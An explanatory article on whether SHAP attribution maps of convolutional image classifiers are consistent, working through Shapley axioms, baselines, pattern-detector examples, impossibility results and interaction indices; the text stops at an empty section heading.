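# Are SHAP explanations of convolutional image classifiers consistent?

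## How SHAP divides a classifier's output among pixels

An image classifier is a program that takes an image, as a grid of pixel values, and returns a score for each class on a list, such as "dog" or "the digit 8". An attribution map is a grid of the same size that gives each pixel a number, called its attribution, which is the pixel's share of the score for one chosen class. The attribution is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if the pixel lowered it. Software usually draws positive attributions in red and negative ones in blue.

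Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a popular way of computing such shares. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee treated the model's output as the earnings and the input features as the team. In one demonstration, they used SHAP on a handwritten-digit classifier that was a convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image.

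Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the features identically. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that many disagreements come from assumptions users rarely see. When a SHAP map of a convolutional network looks unstable or incoherent, the cause may lie in the Shapley value itself, the choice of what replaces a missing pixel, the algorithm that estimates the value, or the network.

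### Players, coalitions and missing pixels

The units that receive attributions are called players, and for images they are usually pixels. A colour pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) describes the usual convention, in which the three are added or removed together so that each pixel gets one attribution. Players can also be larger. LIME, an older method that Lundberg and Lee fitted into the same framework, divides the image into patches and keeps or removes each patch as a whole.

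A coalition $S$ is a subset of the players. The value function $v(S)$ is the network's output when every player outside $S$ is removed from the image. This is the ordinary prediction when $S$ contains all the players, and the output for an image with every pixel removed when $S$ is empty.

But a convolutional network needs a number in every cell of the grid, so nobody can simply delete a pixel. Something has to stand in for it, and that something is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: zeros, the average over the data, a sample from the training set, or a structured substitute such as a blurred copy of the image. They also separate three value functions, where $x$ is the image, $x_S$ is the part that stays, $\bar S$ is the set of removed players and $x'$ is the baseline:

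- the single-reference value, $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$, with one fixed baseline;
- the interventional value, which averages $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ over many baselines, drawn without regard to the pixels that stay;
- the conditional value, $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, which averages over the images that could plausibly go with the pixels that stay.

Suppose the removed pixels cover a dog's head. A fixed grey baseline replaces them with grey. An interventional baseline replaces them with the same patch from random training photographs, which may show sky or a car door. A conditional baseline replaces them with what usually appears above a dog's body, which is mostly dogs' heads. Sarpong and Commey note that the interventional and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent, but neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent.

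Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional version, then simplify it using two assumptions. If the features are independent, values for the missing ones can be drawn from the data without regard to the rest. If the model is also linear, a single average value can replace each missing feature. Neither assumption holds for a convolutional network applied to photographs. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose algorithm in Lundberg and Lee's paper, in effect estimates an interventional value. So a typical SHAP map measures something somewhat different from the value Lundberg and Lee define, and the choice of baseline can change the map.

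### The formula, worked through for two pixels

Put the players in some order and add them one at a time, starting from the empty coalition. The output changes each time a player joins, and that change is the player's marginal contribution in that order. The Shapley value of player $i$ is its marginal contribution averaged over all $n!$ orders of the $n$ players:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

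Here $\pi$ runs over the orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same set in front of $i$, and collecting them gives the version that most papers print:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

$N$ is the set of all players. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, because there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after.

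In an example image with two pixels, A and B, the classifier's output is 1 when both are at the baseline, 3 when only A is present, 2 when only B is present, and 8 when both are present. The pixels can be added in two orders, A first or B first.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 − 1 = 2 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| B, then A | 8 − 2 = 6 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Average | 4 | 3 |

So A gets 4 and B gets 3, which add up to 7, the difference between the full output, 8, and the empty one, 1. Alone, A raises the output by 2 and B raises it by 1. The other 4 appear only when both pixels are present. The Shapley value splits this interaction evenly, giving 2 to each pixel. The even split follows from a fairness rule rather than from anything inside the classifier.

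Two players form four coalitions. An image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and therefore $2^{784}$ coalitions, or about $10^{236}$. Lundberg and Lee ran Kernel SHAP on their digit network with 50,000 samples. Except in special cases, then, a pixel-level SHAP map is an estimate of the Shapley values and is subject to estimation error.

### The axioms and SHAP's three properties

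The case for using this average, and no other, rests on a uniqueness theorem. Textbook lists of the axioms vary a little. *The Explanation Game* (2019) has the usual four:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole payoff, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same contribution to every coalition get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a player that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
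- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Dropping some of them allows other rules. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes a wide family called the probabilistic values, which all satisfy linearity and dummy but weight the coalitions differently. Requiring symmetry as well leaves the semivalues, whose weights depend only on the size of the coalition. Of these, only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency.

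Lundberg and Lee stated their case in other terms. They call any explanation additive if it has the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if player $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. They then ask for three properties. Local accuracy means that $g$ equals the model's output when all the players of the original input are present. It is efficiency under another name, with $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$. Missingness means that a feature already absent from the original input gets zero, which has no bearing on an ordinary image where every pixel is there to begin with. (The word is a trap for readers, because *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses "missingness" for the dummy axiom.) Consistency compares two models. If a player's marginal contribution is at least as large in model $f'$ as in model $f$ for every coalition, then its attribution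 in $f'$ must be at least as large as in $f$.

The consistency property predates SHAP. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, called it strong monotonicity and proved, without assuming linearity or dummy, that it determines the Shapley value together with efficiency and symmetry.

Lundberg and Lee left symmetry off their list because they mistakenly thought it was redundant. A later comment, *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, shows this with a counterexample in which each player receives its marginal contribution in one fixed order. For the two pixels above, adding A first gives A 2 and B 5, while adding B first gives A 6 and B 1. Both divisions add up to 7. Both also satisfy consistency, because a player whose contributions are larger in every order has a larger contribution in the chosen one. Any weighted average over orders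 has the same two properties. The comment traces the error to a step in the proof that relies on an unstated assumption that the names of the features cannot matter.

A rule that always added pixels from the top left to the bottom right would satisfy all three properties as printed, but it would let a pixel's credit depend on its place in the grid. Adding the symmetry axiom rules this out. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) deliberately omits symmetry because it finds the four axioms too restrictive for explaining models. Kumar and colleagues describe how that approach favours orders in which causes come before their effects. Pixels in a photograph have no obvious causal order, so weighting all orders equally seems the natural default.

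### Two different things called additivity

The "additive" in SHAP's name refers to the form of $g$, a constant plus one fixed term for each player present. In the two-pixel example, $g = 1 + 4z_A + 3z_B$. This matches the classifier's output of 8 with both pixels present and 1 with neither. With A alone, $g$ gives 5 but the classifier gives 3, and with B alone, $g$ gives 4 but the classifier gives 2. Local accuracy makes $g$ match the classifier on the full image, and the choice of $\phi_0$ makes it match on the empty one, but $g$ need not match the classifier when only some of the pixels are present.

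The gap is wider in an example from Lundberg and Lee. A model gives a sickness score of 5 to a patient with either fever or cough, 2 to a patient with both, and 0 to a patient with neither. For a patient with both, fever adds 5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1, and the same goes for cough. The additive explanation then gives a patient with fever alone a score of 1, while the model gives 5. Lundberg and Lee asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to assign the credit in this story and one other, and the answers matched SHAP far better than they matched LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference input back through a network. This is fair evidence that SHAP divides credit as people would, but not that the shares predict what happens when a symptom is removed. In this example even the direction is wrong, because cough has a positive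 share but removing it raises the score from 2 to 5.

The linearity axiom, which many texts call the additivity axiom, relates attributions across models. If two classifiers have the same players and baselines, the attributions for the sum of their outputs are the sums of their separate attributions. *Asymmetric Shapley values* interprets the axiom as a statement about ensembles, where several models contribute to one output. The axiom also applies within a single network. The map explaining the difference between the raw scores for "8" and "3" equals the map for "8" minus the map for "3". Score maps cannot be combined this way to explain the probabilities that the softmax function produces, because the probability of a class is not a weighted sum of the scores.

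None of this makes the network additive in its pixels. For example, we can add to the two-pixel classifier a second classifier that outputs 10 when both pixels are present and 0 otherwise. The second classifier's output comes entirely from the interaction between the pixels, and its Shapley values are 5 and 5. The combined classifier has Shapley values 9 and 8, as linearity requires, but it is further from being a sum over pixels than the original was.

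Some models are themselves sums of one term per feature. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that the attribution is $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. Wang and colleagues discuss generalised additive models, in which each term can be any function of one feature, however complicated. For these models, a feature's Shapley value is its term minus that term's value at the baseline, and $g$ gives the correct value for every coalition. Wang and colleagues add that such models are too limited for images, where a pixel's meaning depends on its neighbours.

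### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional network builds its output from filters, which are small grids of weights. Wang and colleagues break the operation into three steps: cut the image into overlapping patches, multiply each patch by the filter's weights, and put the results back in a grid. The resulting grid is a feature map, with high values where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. For a single-channel image $x$ and a filter $w$ with constant $b$, the feature map at position $p$ is

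$$y[p] = b + \sum_{q} w[q]\,x[p+q]$$

The weights $w[q]$ do not depend on $p$, which means the filter is shared across positions. If the whole image moves by $t$ cells to become $x[p-t]$, the feature map moves by the same amount to become $y[p-t]$. This property is called translation equivariance. Functions that act on each cell separately, such as setting negative values to zero, preserve it.

A classifier's output usually should not depend on where the dog is, so the network has to discard position at some point, which it does mostly through pooling. Max pooling replaces a group of cells with their largest value, and average pooling replaces it with their mean. If the group is the whole feature map, shifting the map changes neither value, so the output is translation invariant. The exception is at the edges, where parts of the pattern can leave the frame and the filter covers padding instead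 of image.

Most networks also pool over small windows in earlier layers, which makes the invariance only approximate. For example, max pooling each pair of cells in the feature map 3, 5, 0, 0 gives 5, 0. If the map moves one cell to the right, to 0, 3, 5, 0, the result is 3, 5, which is not a shifted copy of 5, 0. If it moves two cells, the result is 0, 5, which is a shifted copy. A final average over the pooled cells would be 2.5, 4 and 2.5 for the three positions, although the pattern is the same in each. A final maximum would be 5 each time.

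Layers without shared weights weaken the guarantee further. The digit network in Lundberg and Lee's demonstration had two convolution layers followed by two dense layers, which use separate weights for each position. Such a network may learn to treat shifted digits alike, but its dense layers don't ensure that it will.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

SHAP's consistency property is a relation between two models on the same input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, show why it is desirable by comparing two decision trees. The first gives a high score only to patients with both fever and cough. The second is the same, except that a cough always adds to the score. Cough matters more in the second tree, but three standard importance measures assigned it less importance there. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first tree's score for both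 symptoms is 8, a cough adds 2 in the second tree, and patients are spread evenly over the four combinations of symptoms. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of cough rises from 3 in the first tree to 4 in the second, while that of fever stays at 3.

People who ask whether an explanation is consistent often mean whether it is stable, so that attributions change little when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed of a training run or slight noise in the image. SHAP's consistency property does not guarantee this. Suppose retraining the two-pixel classifier gives outputs of 1, 5, 6 and 8 for neither pixel, A alone, B alone and both. The predictions for the full and the empty image are unchanged, but the Shapley values are now 3 for A and 4 for B, which reverses their ranking. This does not violate consistency, because the property covers only changes that go the same way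 in every coalition, and A's contribution grew from 2 to 4 in one order and shrank from 6 to 2 in the other. Even where the property applies, it fixes only the direction of the change in attribution, not its size.

If two networks' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every coalition, their marginal contributions differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so do their Shapley values, which are averages of those contributions. But this bound requires the networks to agree closely on every partly masked image, and ordinary accuracy tests use only whole images. Two networks can therefore agree on every photograph in the test set and disagree badly on masked ones. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. The attack uses models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the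 explanation looks fair.

A third meaning of consistency is translation equivariance, which requires the attribution map to shift when the image shifts. SHAP's consistency property does not guarantee this either, because it compares models on a fixed image. For example, suppose a linear classifier has weight 3 on pixel A, weight −1 on pixel B and a baseline of zero. A bright pixel of value 1 gets an attribution of 3 at A and −1 at B. These attributions are exact Shapley values and satisfy SHAP's consistency property, but the map does not shift with the image because the classifier's output itself depends on position.

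Equivariance comes from symmetry, in the form used by the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, where attributions move with the labels when the players are relabelled. A shift relabels the pixels, so the exact Shapley map shifts with the image if three conditions hold. The network must give exactly the same output for an image and its shifted copy, and for every matching pair of partly masked versions. The baseline must be a uniform colour, and pixels that leave one edge must come back at the opposite edge. Each coalition in the original image then has the same value as the shifted coalition in the shifted image. In a real classifier, pooling windows and image borders break these conditions slightly, and dense layers or a baseline that varies across the image can break them substantially. An estimator that samples coalitions at random adds its own error, which differs between the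 two images even when the exact values agree.

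## A detector that finds a pattern anywhere in the image

A single filter and pooling step can illustrate how Shapley values behave when a network detects the same pattern anywhere in an image. The input is a row of five pixels, each bright (1) or dark (0), and the pattern is two bright pixels side by side. The filter adds each pair of neighbouring pixels and subtracts 1, and the next step sets negative results to 0. The resulting feature map is 1 wherever both neighbours are bright and 0 elsewhere. Max pooling over the whole map outputs 1 if the pattern appears anywhere and 0 otherwise.

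Because the baseline is dark, a pixel that is already dark looks the same whether or not a coalition includes it. Such a pixel is a dummy and its SHAP value is zero, so only bright pixels can have nonzero values.

### One copy and two copies

The image 1 1 0 0 0 contains one copy of the pattern, made of pixels $a_1$ and $a_2$. The output goes from 0 to 1 when the later of the two is added. Each pixel is the later one in half of the orders, so each gets a SHAP value of 1/2.

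The image 1 1 0 1 1 holds a second copy, B, made of pixels $b_1$ and $b_2$. To write down its value function, let $u(T)$ be 1 when a coalition keeps all of the set $T$ and 0 otherwise. The value function for one copy was $u(A)$. For two copies it is

$$v = u(A) + u(B) - u(A \cup B)$$

The last term corrects a double count. The right-hand side is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 if only A is complete, and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both are.

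Game theorists call $u(T)$ a unanimity game. The members of $T$ are interchangeable and every other player is a dummy, so each member has a Shapley value of $1/|T|$. Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2026) recall in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* that any value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and that the Shapley value splits each weight evenly among the members of its set. Here $a_1$ gets 1/2 from the first term, nothing from the second and −1/4 from the third, for a total of 1/4. The other three pixels also get 1/4 each.

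Counting the orders in which pixels can be added gives the same result. The second pixel added completes a copy of the pattern in a third of the orders, and the third pixel does in the rest, so the fourth never adds anything.

Copy A's credit falls from 1 to 1/2 when B appears, even though A's pixels have not changed and the feature map still has a 1 at A. With $k$ copies, each gets $1/k$. If a network recognised buildings by their windows and pooled this way, each of ten identical windows would get a tenth of the credit that a lone window would get. These are exact Shapley values, so estimation error does not cause the drop.

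Sum pooling behaves differently. It adds up the feature map instead of taking the largest value, so the value function is $u(A) + u(B)$ and the output is 2. Each pixel gets 1/2 and each copy keeps its full credit of 1, however many others there are. (Average pooling divides the same sum by a fixed number of positions, so it keeps the copies' credits separate too.)

Copies can also overlap. In the image 1 1 1 0 0, pixel 2 belongs to two copies, and the value function under max pooling is $u(\{1,2\}) + u(\{2,3\}) - u(\{1,2,3\})$. Pixel 2 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and pixels 1 and 3 get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each. This time the ranking matches the effect of deletion, because deleting pixel 2 drops the output to 0, while deleting only pixel 1 or only pixel 3 leaves it unchanged.

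### A strong copy and a weak one

Real filters return graded matches. Suppose that copy A scores 1.0 and copy B scores 0.9, and treat each copy as one player.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.0 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With pixels as players, the totals for the two copies are the same. In general, if the stronger copy scores $s$ and the weaker one scores $w$, the stronger copy gets a credit of $s - w/2$ and the weaker one gets $w/2$.

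Deleting A lowers the output by only 0.1, to 0.9, because the detector then responds to B, and B's attribution rises from 0.45 to 0.9. Deleting B instead leaves the output at 1.0 and raises A's attribution from 0.55 to 1.0. Someone who used the original map to predict these drops would have expected 0.55 and 0.45, but the actual drops are 0.1 and 0.

### No additive explanation fits

Perhaps some other set of attributions would do better. For the two equal copies, it is possible to show that none does well. Take any additive explanation $g$. Add its predictions for the two complete copies, and then its predictions for two mixed pairs:

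$$g(a_1,a_2) + g(b_1,b_2) = 2\phi_0 + \phi_{a_1} + \phi_{a_2} + \phi_{b_1} + \phi_{b_2} = g(a_1,b_1) + g(a_2,b_2)$$

The two totals are equal because each uses every pixel once. But the detector outputs 1 for each complete copy and 0 for each mixed pair, so the true totals are 2 and 0. The absolute errors on these four coalitions must therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one error is 1/2 or more.

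This argument applies to any method that predicts the output by adding one number per pixel, including SHAP and LIME. The Shapley explanation's worst error equals the lower bound. It predicts 1/2 for every pair of pixels, so it is off by exactly 1/2 on all six pairs, and it is off by 1/4 when one or three pixels are present. Reaching the bound is weak evidence that an explanation is good, because one that gives every pixel zero and predicts 1/2 for every coalition has the same worst error.

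Max pooling is not the only cause of this. The sum-pooled detector has the same gap of 2, since each copy still needs both of its pixels. When the players are whole copies, the sum-pooled output equals the number of copies present, so an additive explanation fits perfectly. Under max pooling, the outputs for A alone and B alone add up to 2, while those for neither and both add up to 1, so an additive explanation is still off by at least 1/4 on at least one of these four inputs.

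Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) give the general reason in *Faith-Shap*. To match a value function on every coalition of $d$ players, $d$ attributions must satisfy $2^d$ equations, which is often impossible. The Shapley value matches the function exactly on the empty and full coalitions and minimises a weighted sum of squared errors on the others. With four players, each pair has half the weight of a single pixel or a triple, so the fit gives the least weight to the pairs, where the detector is hardest to approximate.

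A good deal of information disappears in the compromise. Four quite different detectors give each of the four pixels 1/4:

| Detector | Output without $a_1$ | Output without copy A | Output with only $a_1$ and $b_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either complete copy is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All four pixels are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one pixel is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average brightness of the four | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

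All four treat the pixels symmetrically and output 1 for the full image, so the axioms require their SHAP maps to be identical. A reader therefore can't tell from the map what happens when part of the image is missing.

### Fair division and what people use it for

A defender of SHAP can accept this arithmetic and reply that the Shapley value is meant to divide credit, not to predict the effect of deletions. Two copies that do the same job produce one unit of output between them. Giving each copy full credit would make the total two units. Crediting each with the effect of its own deletion would make the total zero, although the output must come from somewhere. An even split seems sensible, and it is not obvious what would be better.

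This defence seems right to me about the word "fair", but accepting it means giving up a lot of what people want from an attribution map.

 

Kumar and colleagues support this point with an example from the philosophy of explanation. A species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When asked why a particular beetle has long wings, people prefer to cite the temperature, which was necessary, rather than the mutation, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing the outcome additively among the temperature and the two mutations conflicts with this preference.

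The beetle example is the same game as the three bright pixels in a row, with the temperature in place of the middle pixel. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation, so the necessary cause gets the largest value. But a large contributor that isn't necessary could also get 2/3, so the value alone doesn't show that the temperature is indispensable. If the image contains two separate copies of the pattern, no pixel is necessary, and the map can't show that either.

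Kumar and colleagues also criticize the linearity axiom, which they call additivity. This axiom makes the Shapley value unique, but they quote a game theory textbook that describes it as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and dummy. Without it, one could give dummy features nothing and split the output evenly among the rest, so the copies scoring 1.0 and 0.9 would get 0.5 each. Kumar and colleagues agree that this rule would be useless for a linear model, because a feature with a huge coefficient would get the same share as one with a tiny coefficient. But they object that the Shapley value does much the same thing to models that multiply features.

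Suppose a model multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. Removing any feature makes the expected output zero, so only the full coalition has any value, and each feature gets $f(x)/d$. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5. This even split is defensible as a measure of what happens when a feature is missing, because losing either one takes the expected output to zero. But it is badly misleading as a guide to which feature to adjust, because a small change to the feature at 0.1 moves the output 100 times as far as the same change to the other. The one-copy detector has the same all-or-nothing form.

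A positive share does not even show whether to raise or lower a feature. Kumar and colleagues use the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2 against an average of 0, so the Shapley value is 2. The score peaks at $x = 1$, so any change lowers it, although the positive value might reasonably lead that person to raise $x$ further.

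A Shapley value of zero doesn't guarantee that a pixel is irrelevant either. Suppose a model outputs 0 when neither of two pixels is present, 1 with only $a$, 2 with only $b$ and 1 with both. Pixel $a$ adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0, although it changes the output in both orders. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves the stronger result that, for some functions and inputs, a feature that matters to the prediction gets a value of exactly zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value.

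The split also depends on which features count as players. Kumar and colleagues take a model with features A and B and add a third feature, C, that always equals B. They use a conditional baseline, so knowing C is as good as knowing B. Suppose the values are 4 for A alone, 6 for B alone and 8 for both. With two players, A gets 3 and B gets 5. With C included, all three get 8/3, or about 2.67. The predictions on real data are the same as before, but A has lost credit and B no longer outranks it. This matters for images because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often near-duplicates.

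These examples matter more if people read the maps as forecasts, and many seem to. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. In an analysis of cancer trials in *Nature*, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival in the trial. The defence of SHAP as fair division does not justify that inference.

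### The impossibility theorem

The Liu example comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, in which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask how much anyone can infer from an attribution about what the model does near the input. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

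The user wants to know how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. There are two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and the user must choose between them by looking only at the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues score the choice by its specificity, the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity, the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is that

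$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, so no way of reading the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

The proof assumes that the baseline puts some weight on values of the feature outside the small interval the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models contains functions that behave in any specified way inside the interval and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. Large enough networks of the usual ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, can represent such functions.

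If an image is a single pixel of brightness 0.5 and the baseline is black, 0, then by completeness the pixel's attribution is $f(0.5) - f(0)$. Two models can both output 1 at brightness 0.5 and rise at the same rate between 0.4 and 0.6, while one outputs 0 for black and the other outputs 2. Their attributions are then 1 and −1, although the models are identical near the image. Conversely, a model that rises near 0.5 and one that falls there can have the same attribution, given suitable outputs for black. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for every attribution and every local behaviour.

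The theorem is a strong result, but it describes the worst case over a large class of models, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about most trained networks. It does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour SHAP recovers correctly. It also does not rule out that training favours models for which attributions are more informative.

It also does not cover the deletion of a pixel when the baseline is a single colour, because deletion moves the pixel out of the small interval. In the one-pixel example, the attribution $f(0.5) - f(0)$ is exactly the effect of deletion. The attribution can differ from this effect only when players interact, and it does differ in the two-copy detector, which uses four pixels.

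To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Average accuracies were 99%, 90% and 80% respectively. They took 20 test images and a sample of 10 pixels for each test. They then changed each pixel's value by up to a tenth of its range and recorded whether the output was higher for brighter or darker values, and whether it was unusually sensitive to the pixel. SHAP's predictions of both were close to chance.

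But so did every other method they tried on images, including plain gradients and LIME. On tabular data with few features, some of these simpler methods did much better than chance. The image result is therefore weak evidence against the Shapley value in particular. The SHAP software they used for images also estimates attributions by blocking out groups of pixels, so it is poorly suited to questions about individual pixels.

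Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism beyond SHAP in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might plausibly be. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees without further assumptions, and gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general. The four detectors that share one SHAP map are a small example of this problem.

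Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. For the two-copy detector this takes three extra evaluations: blank out A, blank out B, and blank out both. The outputs are 1, 1 and 0, which shows that the detector needs only one of the two copies. Many more evaluations are needed when nobody knows where to look. For a ten-pixel watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a network's sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

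### Reporting the interactions

If the trouble comes from squeezing interactions into single-player shares, an obvious remedy is to report the interactions as well. For two players $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $T$ without them, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)$$

The interaction between two players, which an ordinary SHAP map does not show, is positive if they contribute more together than separately and negative if either can substitute for the other. For the two whole copies of the pattern, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under max pooling and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 under sum pooling.

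With more than two players the interaction depends on $T$, so it needs averaging. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens put on an axiomatic footing, uses

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

For the two copies, the only $T$ is the empty set, and the index is −1. The index does not satisfy efficiency once interactions are counted, because the copies' Shapley values of 1/2 each already add up to the output of 1, and including the −1 brings the total to 0.

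Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) proposed *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* to fix this. The user chooses a maximum group size $k$. Groups smaller than $k$ get only the effect they have when added to the empty coalition, and everything else is assigned to groups of size $k$. With $k = 2$, each copy gets 1 and the pair gets −1, for a total of 1. Tsai and colleagues' index, Faith-Shap, also satisfies efficiency, but it fits the individual and group terms together to match the value function as closely as possible. For two whole copies it gives the same 1, 1 and −1, and both explanations are exact on every coalition.

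The indices disagree when the players are pixels, because the term $-u(A\cup B)$ then involves four players and an explanation limited to pairs has to assign it to smaller sets of pixels. The table below gives the results for the two-copy detector. Its last column is the weighted squared error from the fitting problem of Tsai and colleagues.

| Index | Single pixel | Pair within a copy | Pair across copies | Error |
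|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.25 | none | none | 0.31 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.25 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.27 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.14 |

In the Shapley interaction row, the single-pixel term is the pixel's Shapley value minus half the sum of its pair interactions, as Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest. Those interactions cancel here, so the term stays at 0.25.

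All three indices correctly give a positive sign to pixels in the same copy, because the detector needs both, and a negative sign to pixels in different copies, because they are partly redundant. A reader could tell from any of these rows that the image contains two interchangeable pairs, which is an improvement on four equal shares. However, the indices give interactions of different sizes, and there is no agreed way to choose between them.

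Proponents of different interaction indices have each published examples in which a rival index gives a poor result. Dhamdhere and colleagues take a model with three features that each add 1, plus a bonus $c$ when all three are present. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair $c/3$, which adds up to the bonus, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, for a total of $1.5c$. Tsai and colleagues describe a team of eleven in which each member adds 1 and each pair loses 0.1 through friction, except that a member working alone achieves nothing. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per member and −0.091 per pair, close to the expected 1 and −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a positive interaction because it scores each member by what they achieve alone, which is zero.

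*SHAP-IQ* (2023), which offers a sampling method for interaction indices of any order, lists the axioms behind each of the three indices. All three satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy, but they differ in their additional axioms. Unlike the four axioms for single players, their natural extensions to groups do not determine a unique index.

Computation is a bigger obstacle than the choice of index. A 784-pixel MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Capturing the two-copy detector exactly requires groups of four, and there are about 16 billion of those. Computing each interaction exactly also requires a sum over exponentially many coalitions. Jessica writes in a blog post about a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg that explanations with interaction terms are faithful if they go up to the largest interaction in the model, but each added order makes them harder to read. An explanation that is faithful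 to a deep network may be too complex for a person to consider it an explanation.

To reduce the computation, Dhamdhere and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients to pick out a few influential features, then computed interactions among those alone. They tested the method on text and tables, and one of their models was a convolutional network that classified the sentiment of film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", they found an interaction from the negation equal to 0.778 of the total change in output. This result is encouraging for short sentences, but a photograph has far more candidate features, and a first step that ranks them individually could miss pixels that matter only in combination.

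### Choosing regions that do not share the same credit

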